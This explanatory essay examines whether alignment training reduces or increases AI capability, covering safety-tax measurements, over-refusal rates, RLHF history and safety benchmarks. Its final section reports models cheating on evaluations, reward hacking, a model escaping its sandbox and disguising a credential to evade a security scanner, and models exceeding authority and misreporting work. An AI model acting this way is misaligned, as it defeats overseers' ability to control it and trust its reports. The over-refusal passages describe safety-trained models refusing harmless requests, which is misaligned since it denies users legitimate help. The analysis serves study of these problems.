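Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the best change for reasoning is (1, 0) while the best change for safety is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is negative (−0.6), so an ordinary safety step would hurt reasoning. The corrected step, (0, 0.8), does not affect reasoning and keeps most of the push towards safety. This guarantee holds exactly only for very small steps. It also covers only the reasoning problems in the training data, and the method favours those that conflict least with safety, so the problems that safety training would harm most get less protection.

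The reported losses are much smaller than those from plain fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The average on those tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

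Some losses are not visible in these averages. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and gains on other tests offset less than half of that drop. The comparison is also generous to the method, which trains models on reasoning problems as well as safety. Reasoning training alone might have raised the scores. If so, a model whose scores stayed level lost the gain it would otherwise have made. The main results cannot show this kind of loss because they compare each model with itself before the training.

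Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell by a further 1.2 points without the correction for conflicting changes, and by 3.6 without the mix of reasoning problems. Each omission lowered its MATH500 score by about 2.5 points. Mixing data, an ordinary practice that OpenAI had already used for InstructGPT, thus protected the model's abilities at least as much as the new correction did.

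### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can keep all its skills and still refuse to use them. Sun and colleagues measured this over-refusal with three sets of harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones. The model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% after training on safety and reasoning data. When the researchers added harmless requests to the training data and rewarded the model for recognizing and answering them, the rate fell to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. The model's average safety score also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1.

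None of the models in the comparison matched the original's low refusal rate while being reliably safe. Among the other open models, RealSafe-R1 resisted 97% of harmful requests but refused about 65% of harmless ones. A model trained on SafeChain refused only 2% of harmless requests but was safe in just 59% of the harmful cases.

An early version of GPT-4 also refused some harmless requests. It would not say where to find cheap cigarettes, though buying them is legal in most places. OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade responses against written rules, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The released version warned about smoking and then suggested places to look. OpenAI gives this as an illustration and does not report how often the model refused harmless requests.

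Ordinary tests of skill miss most over-refusal, since few mathematics problems look dangerous. For a chemist or security researcher whose legitimate questions look dangerous, over-refusal can matter more than losing a few test points. Filters that run outside a model can also block harmless requests, but a developer can adjust them without retraining the model.

### From small open models to frontier systems

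*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The measurements do not support a claim that strong. GPT-4's exam average did not fall, and two of the three smaller models that Sun and colleagues trained improved slightly. The survey's observation that the published remedies usually leave a slight loss is better supported.

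Researchers found the largest losses in experiments that differ from leading laboratories' practice. They took a finished open model, often a small one, and trained it on a narrow set of refusals with nothing to preserve its other skills. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of the one DeepSeek used and warn that their findings may not carry over to safety training by reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues' comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning also causes a loss, but a smaller one. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that rewarded only safety lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's score by between 3 and 4 points.

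Frontier developers tend to train skill and behaviour together. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pre-training text into RLHF in 2022. The last stage of DeepSeek's training for R1 aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while also "refining its reasoning capabilities", according to its technical report. OpenAI's alignment work on GPT-6 Astra began with the choice of pre-training data. A developer that watches its test scores during training can change the training mix when they fall, though some ability may still be lost. These changes take extra data, compute and experiments, and the final scores may show little sign of that effort.

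A comparison of finished models also suggests that safety and reasoning can coexist. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, tested 32 models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters against a range of attacks. The three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. According to the paper, post-training and distillation (training one model on another's output) may systematically weaken safety. The study did not measure what the safest models would have scored without safety training, so it does not show how much ability they lost.

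A frontier system is very unlikely to lose 30 points on reasoning tests, but it could plausibly lose a point or two on the tests its developer follows. Worse calibration, less variety and unnecessary refusals are more likely to persist, because fewer people measure them and a strong average score can hide them. Companies that adapt open models face a greater risk of large losses, since they often have neither the original training data nor the budget to mix it into their own training.

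Such losses lower a model's capability but don't necessarily slow the growth of capabilities. The developer still has the base model and can train from it again with a better method, as OpenAI is doing after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer's next generation of models begins with new pre-training and need not have the same losses. Measuring the exact loss in a current system would require two versions of the same model, one with skill training alone and one with both skill and alignment training. Only the developers could produce that pair, and the single before-and-after comparison that OpenAI published for GPT-4 is now more than three years old.

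## Abilities gained from alignment training

Alignment training can also make a model better at the tasks people give it. This alignment bonus appeared in the same early RLHF experiments that revealed the losses, and it helps explain why every leading developer adopted the method without being required to. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates abilities or makes existing ones easier to use, and about whether the bonus brought forward the commercial race to build stronger models.

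### InstructGPT and the smaller model people preferred

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare answers from GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. As Leike noted, the contractors preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, Ouyang and colleagues report, InstructGPT won 85% of the comparisons. It won 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Those examples closed about half the gap between the two models, as measured by the formula that links reward scores to preferences.

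Alignment training took far less computation than pre-training. Computation is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the largest model to imitate written answers took 4.9, and the RLHF run took 60, so together they added 1.8%. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost is higher because it also counts researchers and payment for human feedback. A model with 1.3 billion parameters also needs less than a hundredth of the computation GPT-3 needs to write each word. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

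On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although its training data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do both but needed more careful prompting. On one question about a short program, GPT-3 answered correctly about half the time.

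The kind of training data mattered as much as the method. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Contractors preferred those models to a baseline trained on people's written answers 27% and 30% of the time, while they preferred InstructGPT to the same baseline 73% of the time. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing, while the public collections consist largely of classification and question answering. The bonus therefore measures how well a model suits its users' requests. A model can improve by that measure while getting worse at particular skills, as InstructGPT did at translation and reading comprehension.

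### A tax in small models and a bonus in large ones

A month after OpenAI's paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained models of many sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For one set of data, people asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the other, people tried to provoke the model into giving harmful answers and marked the worse one. The team trained the reward model on both sets.

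The researchers then compared each model with and without RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. The small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except a trivia quiz. With examples, they did about as well as before. This suggests that RLHF taught the large models to do without examples but added little to what they could do with them.

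Bai and colleagues found the same split by size in programming. They applied the usual RLHF to models already trained on Python code, with almost no code in the human feedback. The small models got worse at writing functions that pass a set of tests, and the large ones got better. The largest model with RLHF kept its advantage over the version without it even when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts at each problem and tuned the randomness of both versions' answers. This is some evidence against the worry that RLHF makes answers too alike for repeated sampling to help.

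The paper also reports that the gains in programming were modest, and that a code model without RLHF did slightly better than one with it if the prompt began with a couple of code examples. RLHF did not help when the prompt contained buggy code. All the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones.

To explain why size matters, Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models learn new behaviour from less data and forget less of what they had already learned. Their own data on conflicting goals fits this. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy in judging helpfulness, and the largest lost 1.5%. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the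 same company, reported that mild alignment measures brought greater benefits as model size grew and did not compromise large models.

Later work supports only part of this. GPT-4's exam average barely moved after RLHF, which fits the claim that large models lose little but doesn't show a gain. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on refusals lost ability, even though they were well above the size at which Anthropic saw a gain. The smallest model that Sun and colleagues trained gained a little. There is no fixed size above which alignment training improves ability, and the effect depends at least as much on the data and method as on size.

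### Created abilities and usable ones

Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis" and tested it by training a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%.

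If a thousand examples are enough to turn a base model into a good assistant, the model must already have had most of the skill. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests the same thing. But the thousand-example test relied on people's preferences, which favor clear and friendly answers, and it could not show that longer or different training adds no ability. "Superficial" is also misleading for training that can take 31 points off a reasoning score, even if some of that ability is suppressed rather than lost.

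Sheng Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea to emergence in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023). In-context learning is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After more than 1,000 experiments, they argued that most supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. They also argued that training a model to follow instructions lets it use the same capacity without examples. An ability that seems to appear after alignment training may be one the base model would have shown with a better prompt. Bai and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since their large models gained only when the prompt contained no examples.

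This account is incomplete. InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt. A skill that only an expert can get from a model is also of little use to most people, so making it easier to use increases the capability available to the public, whether or not it increases what the model can do in the laboratory.

### How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

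The dispute over emergence affects how to interpret all these before-and-after tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extending the results of smaller models. One of their dozens of examples came from alignment-style training. In an earlier experiment, training on instructions had hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

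Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the expected score is:

score = p^10

Now suppose that each larger model gets one more digit right on average than the last.

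| Digits right on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.6% |
| 7 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 10.7% |
| 9 | 34.9% |

The models improve steadily when each digit is scored separately, but on the all-or-nothing test the first three seem unable to add and the fifth seems to have acquired the skill suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored arithmetic with partial credit, the jumps mostly became smooth curves.

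The same arithmetic applies to alignment training. If RLHF raised a model's accuracy on each digit from 80% to 90%, its score on this test would more than triple, which could be mistaken for a new ability. Similarly, a small drop in accuracy per digit could look like a large loss of ability. Test format can mislead in other ways. Bai and colleagues noticed that some of their scores rose sharply at a certain model size because they had listed the answer choices in the prompt, which helped large models and hurt small ones.

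However, an all-or-nothing score is sometimes a better measure of a model's usefulness than partial credit. A program with one wrong line may be worthless to the person who asked for it, so the model's usefulness to that person can jump even if its underlying skill grew smoothly.

Some jumps in ability do not come from alignment training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how often models of four sizes removed offensive words from a sentence when given feedback.

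| Model | About 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

Accuracy rises sharply with model size in both rows. At 175 billion parameters, the difference between the rows is small enough to be due to chance, so here instruction training neither created the ability nor brought it out.

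### What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

Since 2024, developers have heavily used reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answers to mathematics and coding problems. This method is otherwise much like RLHF, so its results help settle whether RLHF can create abilities at all.

Some findings suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), several teams have found that base models already check their work and go back to correct mistakes, and one concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. Another team recovered much of the gain without any training by starting the base model's answer with a short cue from the training data, such as "Alright". In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped models solve more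 problems at the first attempt, but that base models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts.

In theory, reinforcement learning should struggle to teach a model to solve problems it never gets right, because the model learns only from its own attempts and earns no reward without a correct solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can still add new abilities by making the model better at small sub-tasks it already solves sometimes, which it can then chain into solutions it could not have found before. Other studies that support this view report that trained models do better than the original models even when both get many attempts.

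A calculation shows how training can either bring out an existing ability or add a new one. Suppose a problem has ten steps. If the base model gets each step right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts, but with 256 attempts it has a 79% chance of at least one success. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time at the first attempt. In this case, training seems to have brought out an ability that was already there. Now suppose the base model gets each step right only 20% of the time. It would solve the ten-step problem about once in 10 million attempts, so training on that problem would be hopeless. But it would solve a two-step problem 4% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short problems raised each step to 90%, the model would again solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. The base model could already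 do each step some of the time, but the ability to solve the whole problem is new for any practical purpose.

The effect of pausing post-training depends on whether post-training brings out existing abilities or builds new ones. If it mainly brings out existing abilities, a developer that pauses it still has a model with those abilities in its weights, and someone else with access might bring them out with fewer resources. If it builds long chains of reasoning that the model could not produce before, a pause delays the abilities. Present evidence suggests that RLHF of the kind used for InstructGPT mostly brings out existing abilities, while large-scale reinforcement learning on hard problems at least partly builds new ones.

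### Whether RLHF research hastened the race

RLHF came largely from people who worked on it for safety reasons. If it made chatbots good enough to sell, their work may have sped up the growth of the capabilities they worried about. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the RLHF work he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

He argued first that the acceleration was small. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that developers would have come to RLHF soon anyway as its commercial value grew. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to be small, because they are a small share of the field and do not aim to speed it up. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

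Christiano claimed that RLHF benefited alignment research. People who study harder problems, such as a model that deceives its evaluators, need a working version of the basic method to build on and a real system in which to observe failures. Several more ambitious proposals use the same components, including debate, in which two models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to judge alone. Christiano also thought that withholding RLHF would only have hidden how capable language models had become, leading to a more abrupt advance when people found out. He did not claim that all work on RLHF helps with alignment, and said researchers should show that each project addresses an important failure.

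The first critic to reply in the comments, about two months after ChatGPT came out, found the defence baffling. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He also argued that RLHF was not inevitable. By his count, a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic because many of the same people worked there.

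They disagree about what would have happened without the research, which depends on two separate questions. The first is whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano credited its success to a free and simple chat window, training on conversation, and a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. He also said that two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, differed modestly, although only the second had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model. This comparison is a weak test because the earlier model had also trained on answers that human reviewers rated highly, as another commenter noted, and the two may have differed in their pre-training data.

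Other evidence favours the critic. InstructGPT beat a model trained on written answers alone in 73% of comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. He took it as a sign of what a chatbot without RLHF would have been like, and called it "economically unviable". But his claim that Sydney had been trained without RLHF rested on an outsider's guess. Another commenter mentioned Character.AI, a popular service that seemed to rely mostly on prompts and imitation, though its models might have had RLHF too. Some chatbot would probably have succeeded without RLHF, but it seems less likely that it would have succeeded as early or pleased as many people.

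The second link is between ChatGPT and the pace of research. After the critic explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, or 2 to 5%. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that without the ChatGPT release AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as average AI spending because more of it was aimed directly at AGI. Multiplying his factor by Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race. None of these figures is based on measurement, but the two sides disagree less than the tone of the argument suggests.

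Another commenter objected that if RLHF would have been developed anyway, its alignment benefits would have come anyway too, just as its harms would. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most contributions to science are of this kind. That is true, but bringing the harms forward matters too. Developing RLHF earlier gave alignment researchers a working method to study and companies a product to sell, with the same head start for both. Christiano thought the researchers' head start was worth more because little work to reduce AI risk was under way in 2018, so a faster schedule would cut little of it short. His critic gave more weight to the companies' head start. The record since then can't settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed if RLHF had arrived two years later.

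### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

If alignment and capability can rise together, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure how far popular safety tests allow this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into one number for each model:

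capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's score on one test, rescaled so that all tests have the same average and spread. Each w is a weight. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, sets the weights so that the total separates the models as widely as possible. This total accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. At 100% the two rankings are identical, at 0% they are unrelated, and at −100% they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe.

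| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a proxy for human preference | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
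| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests had correlations in that range, and a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but were also more likely to flatter the user.

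Calibration results can depend as much on the formula as on the subject. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. By this second measure, chat models were worse calibrated than base models, so the loss of calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 was common.

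In 2022, a small InstructGPT model with alignment training could beat a model more than 100 times its size that had none. Among chat models that have all had such training, people mostly prefer the more capable one, as the high figures for human preference indicate. This suggests that much of the gain from alignment training was a one-time increase in usable capability, which a developer cannot repeat by training for the same preferences again.

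Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that larger models will still have, and leave properties that improve with scale to capabilities researchers. They also ask anyone who publishes a new safety test to report its correlation with capability. Members of the team repeat the first recommendation in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*.

A property can track capability and still matter for safety. A model that gives false medical advice is dangerous even if next year's model will give less of it. A high correlation may also only reflect a poor test. TruthfulQA, for instance, could fail to detect when a capable model knows the truth but says something else. And a correlation of 79% still leaves more than a third of the variation in rankings unexplained, so two equally capable models could differ in ways that matter.

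A commenter on the post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. If developers began to remove knowledge of weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP would turn positive, even if the test stayed the same. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a first step towards finding out which problems will persist. The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now more than two years old, so the correlations need to be recalculated on newer models before anyone relies on them.

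### The case for methods with a negative tax

Some researchers want to look deliberately for methods that improve both alignment and capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, assumes that commercial pressure for more capable AI is too strong to stop. If so, companies will always be tempted to drop a safety method that puts them at a disadvantage, but even those that care little about safety will adopt one that also makes their models more capable. In the best case the post describes, a technique would remove the danger of human extinction and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it.

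RLHF is their main example. They also cite OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, which were better at hard problems and resisted jailbreaks more often. They credit both gains to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, though a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way. They are more hopeful about methods that do not yet exist in a strong form, such as designs in which a model takes other people's goals into account as part of its own. They call the idea "fairly speculative" and say it would be unwise to push ahead with capabilities without a robust method of this kind.

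In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities. This is weak support, because a person could disagree with such a sweeping statement and still worry a good deal about spillover.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* says that GPT-4 is far more useful and better aligned than its base model. One commenter on the post objected that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same thing in this comparison, because a model that ignores instructions has neither. Another argued that the gain from RLHF comes from teaching a model to be helpful, and that teaching it to refuse may still reduce its capabilities even if the overall effect is a gain. Bai and colleagues' data supports this distinction. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging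 harmlessness, and vice versa.

Alignment work that improves a model's capabilities can still slow a developer down if the same compute would have improved them more elsewhere. Suppose a developer spends some compute on alignment and its model gains 1 point on Epoch's index, but capability research would have gained 2 points with the same compute. The developer is then 1 point behind where it could have been, which is about three and a half weeks of progress at 15 points a year. For a company deciding what to fund, the relevant comparison is between these two uses of compute, not between the model's scores before and after alignment work.

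The most serious objection is that a profitable method raises risk. One critic argued that RLHF makes AI more valuable and so encourages companies to build more of it. It also removes visible failures that might have made them more careful. The researchers replied that companies will push ahead in any case, and that they welcome only techniques that draw developers away from other routes to the same capability. By that reasoning, a safer method redirects growth without changing its rate if it replaces another method that would have brought the same gain, but speeds growth up if developers use it in addition to the other methods. RLHF probably did some of both.

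*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* implies that safety funds should not go to alignment methods that improve products, because companies will pay for those anyway. This is convincing for a method that already works, but much less so for one that doesn't work yet. RLHF took about five years of effort, much of it by people with safety in mind, before it helped produce a mass-market product. If Christiano's critic is right that no other company was close to building it, such methods need early support from outside the market, and the people who provide that support bear more of the responsibility for the faster growth in capabilities that follows.

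## Misbehaviour that makes a capable model unusable

A model may be unusable even for work it has the skill to do if it departs from the task its user set, exceeds the authority the user gave it or gives a false account of what it did. In such cases, better alignment can increase the model's usable capability without adding any new skill.

Honest reporting can matter more than extra skill. Suppose a person has ten tasks that would each take eight hours. Model A completes eight and reports the other two as failed. If the person can rely on its reports, only 16 hours of work remain. Model B completes nine but reports all ten as finished. If checking takes two hours a task, the person spends 20 hours checking all ten and eight more redoing the failed one. Model A therefore saves 64 hours, while Model B saves 52 despite completing more tasks.

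Unauthorized actions can waste even more time. If one task in 100 leads to damage that takes 1,000 hours to repair, repairs average ten hours a task, more than the eight hours the model could save.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make it hard even to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR set out to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test contained more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

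chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

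| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The estimates differ so much because any horizon longer than the tasks is an extrapolation. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks, a curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the eight-hour figure to 70%, the curve becomes much flatter and the horizon rises to about 210 hours.

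Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure comes closest to what a user could rely on, but it may understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced different estimates. METR judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models.

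### How training can teach a model to cheat

Much of this cheating probably begins as reward hacking, which means earning high reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. When a program checks a model's answers, it rewards any answer that passes, including one that exploits a flaw in the check.

When problems are harder, cheats make up a larger share of the successes that training reinforces. Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts at a problem, and the exploit always passes the check. If the model's honest attempts succeed half the time, about 2% of the reinforced successes are cheats. If its honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, about half of those successes are cheats. As training continues, the exploit becomes more common because it works every time and honest work rarely does. Developers who train on harder problems to gain capability therefore need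 better checks.

Reward hacking may also spread to other behaviour. A model could learn a narrow trick that works on one kind of test, or it could learn to get around restrictions in general, and either would earn the same reward in training. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other settings. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This goes well beyond gaming a test, although nobody outside OpenAI can trace it to a particular reward.

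### OpenAI's long-running internal model

Training a model to persist can have similar effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. But when OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed.

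In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model was in a sandbox, a barrier that isolates it from outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, got through and submitted the result.

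OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, so OpenAI's failure to contain the model gave a research result to its competitors. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, and one related entry came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential to hide it from the scanner. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

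Short tests can easily miss such behaviour. If each action carries a risk q of breaking a rule, independent of the others, then:

chance of completing n actions without a violation = (1 − q)^n

If each action carries a one in 1,000 risk of a violation, a model completes a ten-action task without a violation 99% of the time, but a 1,000-action task only 37% of the time. Half of its runs will include a violation by about 690 actions. Cutting the risk to one in 10,000 raises the share of 1,000-action runs without a violation to 90%. A developer that doubles how long its model can work must therefore halve the risk per action to keep each run equally safe.

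OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Following an old instruction after hours of work requires skill as well as good behaviour, so this training probably improved both. OpenAI also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it.

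The company then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. It was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

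### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI presented better alignment as a selling point when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, telling customers they could delegate work to the new model with greater confidence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

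A model may sometimes overstep its authority even if a test records no violations. With zero violations in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 trials. Other tests can also give different results. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other systems depend on). The attacks were simulated and harmed no real systems.

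OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model overstepped its authorized scope and misreported its work. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. The article adds that The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision, did not name the evaluations. The press reports include no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much more capable the model was or how much worse it behaved.

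OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, to do complex work with less human help. People who supervise a model less closely depend more on its account of its work. The model's false reports therefore undermined the main purpose of the product, even though it had become better at finishing tasks.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a stronger Astra model. At a growth rate of 15 index points a year, the delay temporarily reduced publicly available capability by 0.7 to 1.9 points, or by less if GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6.1 Astra would have been.

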